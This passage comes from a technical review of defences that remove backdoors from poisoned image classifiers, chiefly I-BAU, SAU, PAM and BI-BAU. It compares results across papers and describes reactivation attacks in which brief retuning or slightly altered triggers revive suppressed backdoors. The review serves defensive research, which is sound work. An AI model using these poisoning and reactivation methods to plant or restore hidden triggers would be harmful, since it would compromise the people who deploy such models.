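I-BAU worked better against SSBA, which hides a short string in each picture. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, I-BAU lowered the ASR from 91.86% to 3.74%, and SAU lowered it to 1.66%. Presumably one shared perturbation can reach the weakness that the hidden strings exploit. Zhu and colleagues report 9.60% for I-BAU and 12.10% for SAU on the same attack. Another of their experiments started from a poisoned model with the same accuracy and ASR, and SAU left an ASR of 2.70%, so a ten-point gap between two papers may be ordinary variation.

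### Clean labels and entangled triggers

With 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the clean-label SIG attack adds stripes to every training image of the target class. The poisoned PreAct-ResNet18 classified only 84.48% of clean test images correctly, compared with 93.64% at 5% poisoning, probably because it rarely recognised the target class without the stripes. I-BAU raised accuracy to 85.85% and SAU raised it to 88.56%, and both cut the attack success rate below 2%.

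These good results did not always hold on other networks. On VGG19 with the same poisoning, I-BAU left SIG at 90.89%, while SAU left it at 0.11%. At 5% poisoning, I-BAU left it at 95.20% and SAU at 73.47%. Zhu and colleagues, who used ResNet-18, measured 93.62% for I-BAU and 35.22% for SAU.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the hidden-trigger attack, another clean-label method. With its original settings, its attack success rate (ASR) was only 18.30%, too low for a useful test. They strengthened the attack, which raised the ASR to 89.00% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.60% to 73.41%. I-BAU removed this backdoor and raised clean accuracy to 84.06%. This is a weak test of the repair, because an attacker would probably not accept a backdoor that damages the model so visibly.

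The hardest case for I-BAU is Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger. Zhu and colleagues found that I-BAU left its ASR almost unchanged at 99.68%, while SAU cut it to 10.30%. They attribute the difficulty of Narcissus and SIG to entanglement, meaning that the network uses overlapping features for the trigger and for ordinary pictures. In the two-feature example, an entangled trigger would act partly through $x_1$, the feature that carries the real content, so making the model ignore the trigger would also make it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

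Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch create this overlap deliberately. The attacker leaves the correct label on some of the triggered training pictures, so the trigger alone does not determine the model's prediction, and uses a weaker trigger during training than afterwards. Zhu and colleagues report that SAU lowered the ASR from 84.90% to 5.50% for Adaptive-Blend, but only from 88.00% to 31.90% for Adaptive-Patch. They did not include I-BAU in that comparison.

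They conclude that I-BAU performs poorly against most attacks, which is harsher than their figures support. I-BAU left an ASR of 12.30% or less on five of the eight attacks in their main comparison, including Refool, which uses reflections as triggers. It failed against Blended, SIG and Narcissus.

### Replacing the whole picture

Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU lowered ASR from 100% to 0% against the attack that replaces the whole picture with a Hello Kitty image, while accuracy fell from 83.82% to 82.12%.

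The score is less impressive than it looks because every triggered input is the same picture. ASR can therefore only be 0% or 100%, depending on a single prediction. The test shows that I-BAU can make a model forget one memorised picture. It does not show how the method would handle a trigger that replaces most, but not all, of each picture.

### Many targets

I-BAU cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the all-to-all BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 from 85.02% to 10.46%, but accuracy fell from 86.38% to 80.34%. On GTSRB, ASR fell from 95.42% to 0.04% and accuracy rose.

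Wei and colleagues found that I-BAU and SAU both work well against all-to-all versions of BadNets, Blended, Input-Aware, the low-frequency attack and SIG. I-BAU left ASRs between 1.29% and 8.83%, and SAU between 1.02% and 2.17%. Neural Cleanse barely lowered the average ASR, from 84.54% to 84.23%.

The seven-trigger test is harder still. Zeng and colleagues made seven poisoned copies of the training set, each with its own trigger and target class, and combined them into one set of 350,000 images. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU cut the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%. The remaining ASR was highest for the BadNets trigger (18.64%) and lowest for the $\ell_2$ trigger (6.92%). Accuracy fell by 8.5 points, to 77.44%. NAD, which uses a teacher network, reached almost the same accuracy with a lower average ASR (10.93%).

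The ranking reversed on GTSRB. I-BAU left an average attack success rate of 4.18% with 99.09% accuracy, while NAD reduced accuracy to 10.83%. Zeng and colleagues attribute NAD's drop in accuracy to its preprocessing, which flips images at random and so changes the meaning of some traffic signs.

### How much data the attacker poisoned

An attacker who wants to stay hidden poisons as little data as possible, so results at 20% poisoning may overstate how well a defence works. Zeng and colleagues also tested smaller ratios, using the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10. I-BAU left an ASR of 3.42% at 20% poisoning, 9.78% at 5% and 13.08% at 0.5%, which is 250 images. They describe I-BAU as the method least sensitive to the poisoning ratio, but Neural Cleanse left lower ASRs at both of the smaller ratios, 5.58% and 12.90%.

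In Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, lowering the poisoning ratio from 10% to 5% raised the ASR after I-BAU from 13.99% to 35.89% on Blended and from 21.83% to 34.61% on the low-frequency attack. SAU's average ASR over seven attacks was 2.51% at both ratios. When the attacker poisoned up to half of the data, SAU's ASR was at most 2.31% for BadNets, 4.18% for the low-frequency attack and 11.58% for Blended.

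SAU has trouble with low poisoning rates on harder problems. On Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, its remaining ASR on the low-frequency attack rose from 0.97% at 10% poisoning to 44.27% at 5%. ASR before the repair was similar, at 98.57% and 95.99%. This may be because a network trained on fewer poisoned images responds less strongly to the trigger, so the search finds other weaknesses first.

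### Why the papers disagree

The Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10 shows how far results for the same method can spread:

| Test of I-BAU | Poisoned model | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, 10% poisoning | 9.58% |
| Wei and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, 10% poisoning | 63.36% |
| Wei and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, 5% poisoning | 7.63% |
| Wei and colleagues | VGG19, 10% poisoning | 26.22% |
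| Wei and colleagues | VGG19, 5% poisoning | 72.71% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 4.30% |
| Song and colleagues | ResNet-18, two of three runs | 1.14% |

Both tests used the same network and poisoning ratio, so neither factor can explain the difference between 9.58% and 63.36%. Lowering the ratio made the repair easier on PreAct-ResNet18 but harder on VGG19, so the ratio has no consistent effect.

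Instability of the repair is a better explanation. Song and colleagues started all three runs from the same poisoned model, but in one run the ASR did not fall to 10% in any saved round. If I-BAU fails on this attack about one time in three, a paper with a single run could easily report either result. Such failures could occur if the inner loop sometimes climbs to a peak unrelated to the trigger.

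The failure on Tiny ImageNet is more consistent. I-BAU left BadNets above 96% on both networks and at both poisoning ratios, so chance is unlikely to be the cause. Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes may not explain the failure either, because Song and colleagues got BadNets down to 0.77% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with the same 25 clean images per class.

Image size is a more plausible cause. A given $\ell_2$ bound allows half as much change per pixel value on Tiny ImageNet's 64×64 images as on CIFAR's 32×32 images. At 64×64, blending can change an image by an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 22, well above the bound of 10 that Zeng and colleagues used on small images.

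Settings probably matter too. Wei and colleagues ran I-BAU with BackdoorBench's defaults and a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the 0.1 that Zeng and colleagues used in their main tests. They chose SAU's settings themselves and ran it for 20 passes over the clean data on Tiny ImageNet. Too little training cannot fully explain I-BAU's results, since its updates were large enough to reduce accuracy. A fair comparison would tune I-BAU's norm bound, learning rate and number of rounds for Tiny ImageNet as carefully as SAU's settings, and nobody has published one.

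SAU also did worse when other researchers tested it. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.63 points in the original tests by Wei and colleagues and by 6.09 in those by Zhu and colleagues, who measured a loss of 3.13 for I-BAU. The SIG model, whose accuracy rose after repair, explains part of the difference. Without it, SAU's loss in the original tests is 1.42 points, still far below 6.09.

I-BAU can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes with little change in overall accuracy. Song and colleagues compared each class's accuracy before and after repair. On GTSRB with the Input-Aware attack, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points, but the worst-affected class lost 25.19 points. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell by 0.69 points and the worst-affected class lost 29.50. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so some of that loss is noise. Other repair methods showed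 similar losses. A defender who depends on particular classes, such as stop signs, should check them separately.

Conflicting results are common in this field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments, and found that a defence's effectiveness varies substantially with the test setup. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much larger photograph dataset. Researchers rarely tested defences against clean-label attacks, and almost never against an attacker who knows the defence. The evidence for I-BAU and SAU is similar, and most of it comes from small images.

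The table lists the main results by family. Each pair of numbers is clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 unless the row names another dataset. A dash means there is no figure to compare. A low ASR does not guarantee that triggered pictures get their correct labels, or that the backdoor will stay removed after further training.

| Family and attack | Before repair | I-BAU | SAU | Source |
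|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, BadNets | 84.94 / 98.28 | 83.35 / 12.30 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| Fixed patch, BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.15 / 1.21 | 89.31 / 1.53 | Wei and colleagues |
| Fixed patch, BadNets, Tiny ImageNet | 56.23 / 100.00 | 52.67 / 98.31 | 51.52 / 0.53 | Wei and colleagues |
| Blended | 84.82 / 99.78 | 82.30 / 12.96 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 88.66 / 13.99 | 90.96 / 6.14 | Wei and colleagues |
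| Blended | 90.98 / 100.00 | 89.96 / 46.40 | 85.52 / 8.00 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Small norm, $\ell_2$ | 85.26 / 100.00 | 83.48 / 7.48 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| Low-frequency | 85.34 / 99.24 | 83.46 / 18.30 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| Low-frequency | 93.19 / 99.28 | 89.09 / 21.83 | 90.32 / 4.18 | Wei and colleagues |
| Warping, WaNet | 94.36 / 99.62 | 92.86 / 10.80 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
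| Warping, WaNet | 87.28 / 99.90 | 82.46 / 2.80 | 80.08 / 1.82 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Warping, WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | 56.78 / 99.49 | – | 54.65 / 85.75 | Wei and colleagues |
| Sample-specific, Input-Aware | 87.28 / 99.20 | 86.46 / 9.58 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| Sample-specific, Input-Aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 90.29 / 63.36 | 91.59 / 1.27 | Wei and colleagues |
| Sample-specific, SSBA | 88.18 / 99.10 | 84.24 / 9.60 | 80.68 / 12.10 | Zhu and colleagues |
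| Clean-label, SIG | 84.48 / 98.27 | 85.85 / 1.28 | 88.56 / 1.67 | Wei and colleagues |
| Clean-label, SIG | 88.81 / 99.44 | 85.81 / 93.62 | 82.56 / 35.22 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Clean-label, hidden trigger | 73.41 / 89.00 | 84.06 / 0.23 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| Entangled, Narcissus | 91.18 / 99.78 | 88.68 / 99.68 | 85.86 / 10.30 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Entangled, Adaptive-Blend | 90.64 / 84.90 | – | 84.10 / 5.50 | Zhu and colleagues |
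| Entangled, Adaptive-Patch | 90.73 / 88.00 | – | 85.42 / 31.90 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Image replacement | 83.82 / 100.00 | 82.12 / 0.00 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| All-to-all, BadNets | 86.38 / 85.02 | 80.34 / 10.46 | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| All-to-all, BadNets | 91.89 / 74.42 | 89.39 / 1.29 | 90.69 / 1.02 | Wei and colleagues |
| Seven triggers, seven targets | 85.96 / 98.37 | 77.44 / 12.96 | – | Zeng and colleagues |

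## Testing whether the backdoor is gone

A defender who has repaired a model cannot measure its attack success rate (ASR), because only the attacker knows the trigger. Researchers can measure it because they planted the backdoor themselves, but the ASR only measures how well the original trigger works on the current model. The weights may still contain a link between the trigger and the target class that is too weak to change the prediction but easy to strengthen again.

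The two-feature example ended in this state. Its coefficients were 4.74 for $x_1$ and 4.40 for the backdoor term, and image B with the trigger had a score of $-0.34$. But a slightly stronger trigger, which adds 1.1 to $x_2$ instead of 1, raises B's score to 0.10 and puts it back in the target class.

A little more training also revives the backdoor. One gradient step of size 1 on the triggered B, labeled as the target class, raises the score to 0.83. A clean model with the same coefficient for $x_1$ and a backdoor coefficient of 0 needs three such steps. Reactivation tests rely on this difference in speed or search for an altered trigger.

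### Retuning with a few triggered images

Retuning means briefly retraining a repaired model on mostly clean images plus a few triggered ones. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, did this for five passes over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Between one and ten of those images carried the trigger and the target label, compared with the 2,500 used to plant the backdoor.

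They ran the same test on two controls. One was a model that had never been trained on poisoned images. The other was the poisoned model after an "exact repair", which meant retraining it on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. No real defender could do that, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like. The table gives ASR in per cent for ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning. LC is a clean-label attack.

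| Attack | I-BAU, before retuning | I-BAU, after | Exact repair, after | Clean model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.61 | 100.00 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| Blended | 5.77 | 100.00 | 4.93 | 8.12 |
| SSBA | 1.63 | 93.99 | 2.47 | 1.26 |
| LC | 2.49 | 99.29 | 0.41 | 1.33 |

For the Blended attack, a single triggered image fully restored the backdoor. The backdoor also returned after the other four repair methods in the study, but SAU was not among them.

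The relapse was weaker on some networks. On ResNet-50, retuning raised I-BAU's ASR to only 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for LC, but to more than 90% for Blended and SSBA. On DenseNet-161, ASR after retuning was between 78.77% and 91.40%.

The number of triggered images used in retuning matters because any model will learn a backdoor from enough of them. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets and warn that ten would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. A retuning result therefore means little unless a clean model is retuned the same way for comparison.

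An attacker usually cannot retrain someone else's deployed model, so Min and colleagues also built a version that leaves the weights alone and makes small changes to the triggered images. It raised ASR by 66.13 points on average across the five methods. It had little effect on clean models, partly because they added a penalty for changes that worked on the exactly repaired model after their first version also fooled clean models.

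### Altering the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for one small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. The change could move any pixel value by at most 0.05. The table shows average ASR, in per cent, over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
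|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| Repaired by SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| Never poisoned | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The last row greatly weakens the evidence from the first two. The search pushed triggered images into the target class almost as often when the model had no backdoor, presumably because it found ordinary adversarial perturbations. With queries only, it succeeded less often on the SAU models than on the clean ones. I-BAU's average with known weights combines rates ranging from 21.78% for Input-Aware to 99.63% for Blended.

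The gap is clearer on Tiny ImageNet, where the search with known weights succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired models and 39.76% on clean ones, averaged over all the defences. Altered triggers therefore do reveal something left over from the backdoor, but the amount has to be measured by the difference between the two success rates.

The same study measures what remains inside the network with a backdoor existence coefficient. For each layer $l$, it takes the neurons that the trigger affects most and compares their activations on triggered images. Let $S_{\text{rep}}^{(l)}$ be the similarity between the repaired and the poisoned model, and $S_{\text{clean}}^{(l)}$ the similarity between a clean model and the poisoned one. On a scale where identical activations have a similarity of 1, the coefficient over $N$ layers is

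$$\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{\text{rep}}^{(l)}-S_{\text{clean}}^{(l)}}{1-S_{\text{clean}}^{(l)}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the poisoned model. If the similarities in a layer are 0.8 and 0.5, that layer contributes 0.6. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found high coefficients in many repaired models whose ASR was near zero, though the coefficients for I-BAU and SAU were relatively low.

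However, a low coefficient does not guarantee that the backdoor will stay suppressed. Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a rescaled version in which a clean model scores 0.12 and a poisoned one 0.88. Across seven attacks on ResNet-18, models repaired with SAU averaged 0.12, matching a clean model, while those repaired with I-BAU averaged 0.47. But retuning brought back most of the backdoors that SAU had suppressed.

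### The 2026 replication

Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test on SAU and several other defences, including ANP, which prunes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances, and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers. They report that ASR rose back above 80% in most cases for SAU, ANP and BTI-DBF, while never-poisoned models resisted the same retuning.

Their detailed results are more mixed. The last column counts every combination of attack and defence for SAU, ANP and BTI-DBF.

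| Dataset and network | SAU, average ASR before retuning | SAU, average ASR after | Results above 80%, three defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10.83% | 77.73% | 12 of 30 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20.91% | 85.51% | 24 of 30 |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | 9.28% | 45.64% | 7 of 27 |

About half of the results (43 of 87) are above 80%. The relapses are still serious for SAU on CIFAR-10, where ASR rose from 3.00% to 96.90% for BadNets and from 1.80% to 96.10% for WaNet. On GTSRB, however, SAU's repair of BadNets held, with ASR at 0.01%.

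The study's tables don't include a never-poisoned model, so the best reference is an ideal repair that uses the real trigger. After retuning, the ideal repair's average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 10.04%. Most of that came from the reflection attack, Refool, where its ASR rose from 2.60% to 70.80%. Retuning may quickly teach that trigger to any model, so SAU's 88.50% on Refool is weaker evidence that the backdoor survived than its 96.90% on BadNets, where the ideal repair stayed at 0%.

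The two retuning tests may also differ in strength. Min and colleagues added clean images amounting to 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the 2026 paper reports adding 0.02%, or ten images. Unless that is a misprint, triggered images made up a much larger share of its retuning set. The 2026 paper did not retune models repaired by I-BAU, so the evidence that the backdoor returns after I-BAU comes from Min and colleagues, and the evidence that it returns after SAU comes from the replication.

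### Moving further from the poisoned model

To find out why exact repair lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the repaired and poisoned models in different proportions. For ordinary repairs, ASR was above 20% by the time the mixture was half poisoned model. For exact repair, it stayed low until the mixture was more than 80% poisoned model. In the two-feature example, moving 4% of the way back to the original weights makes the trigger work on B again.

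Their response is path-aware minimisation (PAM). At each update, it takes a step of length $r$ from the current weights $\theta$ towards the poisoned weights $\theta_{\text{bd}}$,

$$\tilde\theta=\theta+r\,\frac{\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta}{\|\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta\|},$$

computes the gradient at $\tilde\theta$, and uses that gradient to update $\theta$. The backdoor is stronger at $\tilde\theta$, so the gradient keeps pushing against it after ASR at $\theta$ has already fallen. With $r=0.5$ in the two-feature example, the triggered B scores 0.35 at $\tilde\theta$ instead of $-0.34$, and the gradient from that image is about 1.4 times as large. The training images are the clean set plus images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels.

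On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAM's average ASR after retuning was 4.55%. The repair lowered average clean accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68%. The low ASR is not due to the reconstructed images alone. When Min and colleagues combined these images with sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which also computes gradients at shifted weights, retuning brought ASR back above 92% on all four attacks.

The step length controls a trade-off between accuracy and durability. These are the results for the Blended attack, which started at a clean accuracy of 94.77%:

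| Step length $r$ | ACC after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

In their main CIFAR-10 tests, Min and colleagues set $r$ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender does not know the attack, so cannot choose $r$ this way. Min and colleagues therefore suggest choosing $r$ so that clean accuracy stays above a preset floor, such as 92%. The largest $r$ in the table that meets this floor is 0.7.

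PAM did much worse in the replication. Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured an average ASR of 45.18% after retuning on CIFAR-10, and 58.10% for BadNets, where Min and colleagues had found 3.90%. Clean accuracy fell by about seven points. Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's poor results to the reconstructed triggers, which are poor when the backdoor shares features with ordinary images. That does not explain the BadNets result, because a fixed patch is among the easiest triggers to reconstruct. PAM's average ASR after retuning was still lower than SAU's, which was 77.73%.

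### Losses that overall accuracy hides

A repair that removes the backdoor for good can still damage the model's ordinary work. Song and colleagues, who found the large single-class losses after I-BAU, also explain why overall accuracy misses them. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's share of the test images, then

$$\Delta\text{ACC}=\sum_c w_c\,\big(A_c^{\text{after}}-A_c^{\text{before}}\big).$$

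If a model has 100 equally common classes and the repair lowers accuracy on one of them from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. If another class also gains 30 points, overall accuracy stays the same. When some classes are rarer than others, as in GTSRB, a loss on a rare traffic sign lowers overall accuracy even less.

One example is D3, a method that pushes the weights away from their poisoned values. On a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor, D3 cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points. But the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points across three repetitions, which is too consistent to be an accident of one run.

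Song and colleagues therefore compute how much each class's performance drops, counting gains as zero, and report the largest drop and a summary of the upper tail. The damaged classes varied with the attack and the repair method and were not always the target class, so a defender cannot know in advance which classes to watch.

### Comparing with a never-poisoned twin

Xu and colleagues applied eight defences to never-poisoned twins of their poisoned models. Each twin has the same architecture, training schedule and random seed as the poisoned model, and they accept it only if its ASR is below 5%. The twin's loss of accuracy measures how much a defence harms a model that has no backdoor to remove. SAU reduced the twins' accuracy more than that of the poisoned models.

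On BadNets models trained with BackdoorBench, that loss ranged from 0.13 points for ordinary retraining to 5.70 for I-BAU, excluding one defence that destroyed its twins. I-BAU's twins also lost more than the poisoned models did. A defender who runs I-BAU on a clean model as a precaution could therefore lose nearly six points with no benefit.

Changing a single line in a configuration file can even determine whether a defence lowers or raises accuracy. In BackdoorBench, the training schedules for three attacks, including WaNet and Input-Aware, never lower the learning rate, so the models finish with unusually low accuracy. Retraining then improves them, whether or not they have a backdoor. With the original schedule, never-poisoned WaNet twins gained an average of 1.84 points of accuracy from three defences based on retraining. When Xu and colleagues switched to the normal schedule, the twins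 lost 0.78 points. The BadNets twins lost 0.50 points with their original schedule and gained 2.08 after the opposite switch.

This probably explains why SAU, which moves networks towards one particular accuracy, did not seem to lower the accuracy of the WaNet and Input-Aware models that Wei and colleagues had built with BackdoorBench. I-BAU does not move networks towards a fixed accuracy. CIFAR-10 twins whose starting accuracies spanned 3.07 points still spanned 3.26 points after I-BAU, so it is harder to predict how much accuracy a network will lose.

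A defender without the original training data cannot build an exact twin. Xu and colleagues suggest using an independently trained clean model of the same architecture and recipe instead. Doing so gave an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for defences whose final accuracy varies little between seeds. The clean set also has to be the same size, because fine-pruning lowered a never-poisoned model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

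### A checklist for the defender

Measuring R-ACC and running a reactivation test both require a trigger. To get one, the defender can plant a test trigger in a copy of the suspect model and then repair the copy with the planned settings. This approach has some support from an experiment in the 2026 replication, where a ResNet-18 that learned CIFAR-10 first and a BadNets trigger afterwards ended with about the same accuracy and ASR as one that learned both together. The experiment did not test whether a backdoor added later is as hard to remove as one learned with the task, so removing the test backdoor is necessary evidence, but not proof, that the same repair removes the original.

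1. Measure held-out ACC by class. Set aside part of the clean set before the repair, and score the suspect model on the same images before and after. With 100 held-out images in a class and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 3 points, so a drop of 2 points means little and a drop of 15 means a lot. With five images per class, one changed answer moves the figure by 20 points. In that case, collect more images of the classes that matter most. If a comparable clean model is available, repair it too and note what it loses.

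2. Measure R-ACC on several test triggers. Results differ so much between families that one patch is not enough, so use at least a blended image and a warp as well, each in its own copy. Compare R-ACC with the accuracy of an unpoisoned model on the same triggered images, because the trigger may hide part of the picture. If ASR is low but R-ACC is far below that reference, the repair has replaced the attacker's answer with other wrong ones.

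3. Run a reactivation test with a clean control. Retune each repaired copy on clean images plus a few that carry its test trigger. Do the same to a repaired copy of the suspect model that has never seen that trigger, which serves as the control. Reduce the number of triggered images until the control's ASR stays low. If the first copy's ASR then rises far above the control's, the repair has only suppressed the test backdoor. Delete all the retuned copies afterwards, since they may contain working backdoors.

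4. Stop by a rule that needs no trigger. Before touching the suspect model, set a floor for overall accuracy and for the classes that matter, and take the number of rounds from the rehearsals that passed step 3. Run that many rounds on the suspect model, checking held-out accuracy after each. If accuracy reaches the floor first, do not deploy the model; try another method or get more clean data. Expect this to cost more than published results suggest. Researchers normally choose ANP's pruning threshold by looking at ASR on the test set. When Xu and colleagues replaced that with a rule that never sees ASR, the loss on a never-poisoned twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

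## Later methods with a different inner loop

I-BAU and SAU can both leave a backdoor that returns after brief retuning. Zhu and colleagues showed this for SAU in 2026 and argue that the perturbed pictures used for retraining do not resemble real triggered pictures closely enough. Their method, blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning (BI-BAU), changes what the inner loop searches for. Another line of work, which began with BEEAR in 2024, searches a language model's internal activations instead of its input.

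### Three tasks in a row

When a model learns one task after another, training on a new task can ruin its performance on an old one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is the main problem in continual learning. Zhu and colleagues designed a repair that uses this effect to make the model forget only the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues describe a repaired model as the product of three tasks. The model first learns to classify clean pictures, reaching weights $\theta_c$. It then learns the backdoor, reaching the poisoned weights $\theta_{\text{bd}}$, and the repair moves it to $\theta_u$. A real poisoned model learns the first two tasks together, and usually picks up the backdoor within a few epochs. Zhu and colleagues argue that the order does not matter if the two tasks barely interfere with each other.

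Unlearning is complete, by their definition, if the repaired model gives the same outputs as the clean model on both clean and triggered inputs:

$$f(x;\theta_u)=f(x;\theta_c)\quad\text{for every clean and every triggered } x.$$

This asks for a low ASR and also for an R-ACC as high as a clean model's.

To find out what kind of update achieves this, they assume that the network's output changes linearly with its weights. The difference between the repaired and the clean model is then

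$$f(x;\theta_u)-f(x;\theta_c)=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_u-\theta_{\text{bd}})+(\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta_c)\big].$$

The first bracket is the repair and the second is the change that planted the backdoor. Planting the backdoor should have had no effect on clean images, so the repair must have none either, which means it must be orthogonal to the gradients of the clean task. On triggered images the two brackets must cancel, which happens if the repair is exactly opposite to the backdoor change.

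Zhu and colleagues call this a necessary condition, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. The two brackets need to cancel only in the directions that affect the outputs, and a network with millions of weights has many other directions.

The two-feature example is linear in its coefficients, so the formula is exact there. The clean model has coefficients $(1,0)$ and the poisoned model has $(1,10)$, so the backdoor change is $(0,10)$. The gradients at the clean images, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, are orthogonal to this change. Complete unlearning lowers the backdoor coefficient to 0 and leaves the other at 1. The thirteen rounds of I-BAU ended at $(4.74,4.40)$, which gives every image the right label, but the unlearning is far from complete.

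Even retraining on the real trigger does not produce the ideal update. The triggered image B lies at $(-1,1)$, so training on it with its correct label lowers the backdoor coefficient and raises the other by the same amount. The label flips back when both coefficients reach 5.5. Changing only the backdoor coefficient would require training on $(0,1)$, a trigger with no underlying image, which has no correct label.

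### What the inner loop looks for

Zhu and colleagues therefore turn the condition on weights into a condition on pictures. A useful perturbed picture should behave like a real triggered one. The poisoned model should assign it to the target label, and a clean model should still name its true class. For a cat picture and the target class plane, there are four cases:

| Poisoned model | Clean model | Value for the repair |
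|---|---|---|
| Plane | Cat | Behaves like a triggered picture, so BI-BAU wants it |
| Plane | Plane | The change has made the cat look like a plane, so training on the label "cat" harms accuracy |
| Dog | Cat | An ordinary weakness, or a backdoor with another target |
| Cat | Cat | The change has no effect |

SAU can't distinguish the first two rows because it has no clean model and compares the poisoned model with the one being repaired. BI-BAU has no clean model either, so it has to estimate one.

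The estimate treats the task as blind inversion, which means recovering a hidden source from measurements when the process linking them is also unknown. An example is sharpening a blurred photograph without knowing the blur. In BI-BAU, the hidden source is the perturbed picture, the measurement is its true label, and the unknown process is the clean model.

Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for such problems, alternates between two steps. The expectation step infers the hidden pictures while holding the current estimate of the clean model fixed. The maximisation step improves that estimate while holding the pictures fixed. In BI-BAU, the model under repair serves as the estimate, so these steps become the inner and outer loops of adversarial training.

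The analogy with expectation-maximisation motivates BI-BAU but guarantees little. The exact algorithm never lowers its objective, but its first step must infer the full distribution of hidden pictures, whereas BI-BAU runs 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The first estimate is also poor because the model under repair starts as a copy of the poisoned one. The search then looks for a picture that the same network classifies as both "plane" and "cat", and the best it can find is one to which the network gives each class a probability of about one half.

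### What each loss does

For a picture $x$ with true class $y$, the inner loop searches for the perturbed picture $\tilde x$ that maximises

$$-\text{CE}\big(f_{\text{bd}}(\tilde x),t\big)-\ell_{\text{kd}}+\ell_{\text{prior}},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f_{\text{bd}}$ the poisoned model and $t$ the target label. The first term pushes the poisoned model towards the target. The distillation loss $\ell_{\text{kd}}$ keeps the picture recognisable. It is low when the model under repair still gives the true class and answers much as the poisoned model did on the unaltered picture.

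The prior, $\ell_{\text{prior}}$, works on the features, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. One part rewards feature changes that line up with the difference between the poisoned model's final-layer weights and the current model's. The other part is $-\cos(\beta+k\pi/2)$, where $\beta$ is the angle between the feature change and the image's original features, and $k$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

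That second part is largest when $\beta$ equals $180^\circ-90^\circ k$. With $k=1$, the search tends toward a change at right angles to the picture's content, as the theory requires. Zhu and colleagues set $k$ to 0.8 for most attacks, which gives 108°, but to 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. A $k$ of 0.2 gives 162°, so the change points almost directly against the original features and erases much of the content.

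The outer loop trains on clean pictures and on the perturbed ones, with correct labels, and adds two penalties on the weights. Both use the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on a set of pictures depend on each weight:

$$\ell_{\text{ewc}}=(\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta)^\top F_c\,(\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta),\qquad \ell_{\text{inv}}=\frac{1}{1+(\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta)^\top F_u\,(\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta)}.$$

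The first, elastic weight consolidation, comes from continual learning. Its matrix $F_c$ is computed on the clean pictures, so it discourages changes to weights that matter for clean predictions. The second uses the perturbed pictures and rewards changes to the weights that matter for predictions on them. It equals 1 at the poisoned weights and falls to 0.5 when the quadratic form reaches 1 and to 0.1 when it reaches 9. Both have zero gradient at the poisoned weights, so neither affects the first update.

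An ablation on four CIFAR-10 attacks (BadNets, Refool, Input-Aware and SSBA) separates the terms that protect accuracy from those that target the backdoor:

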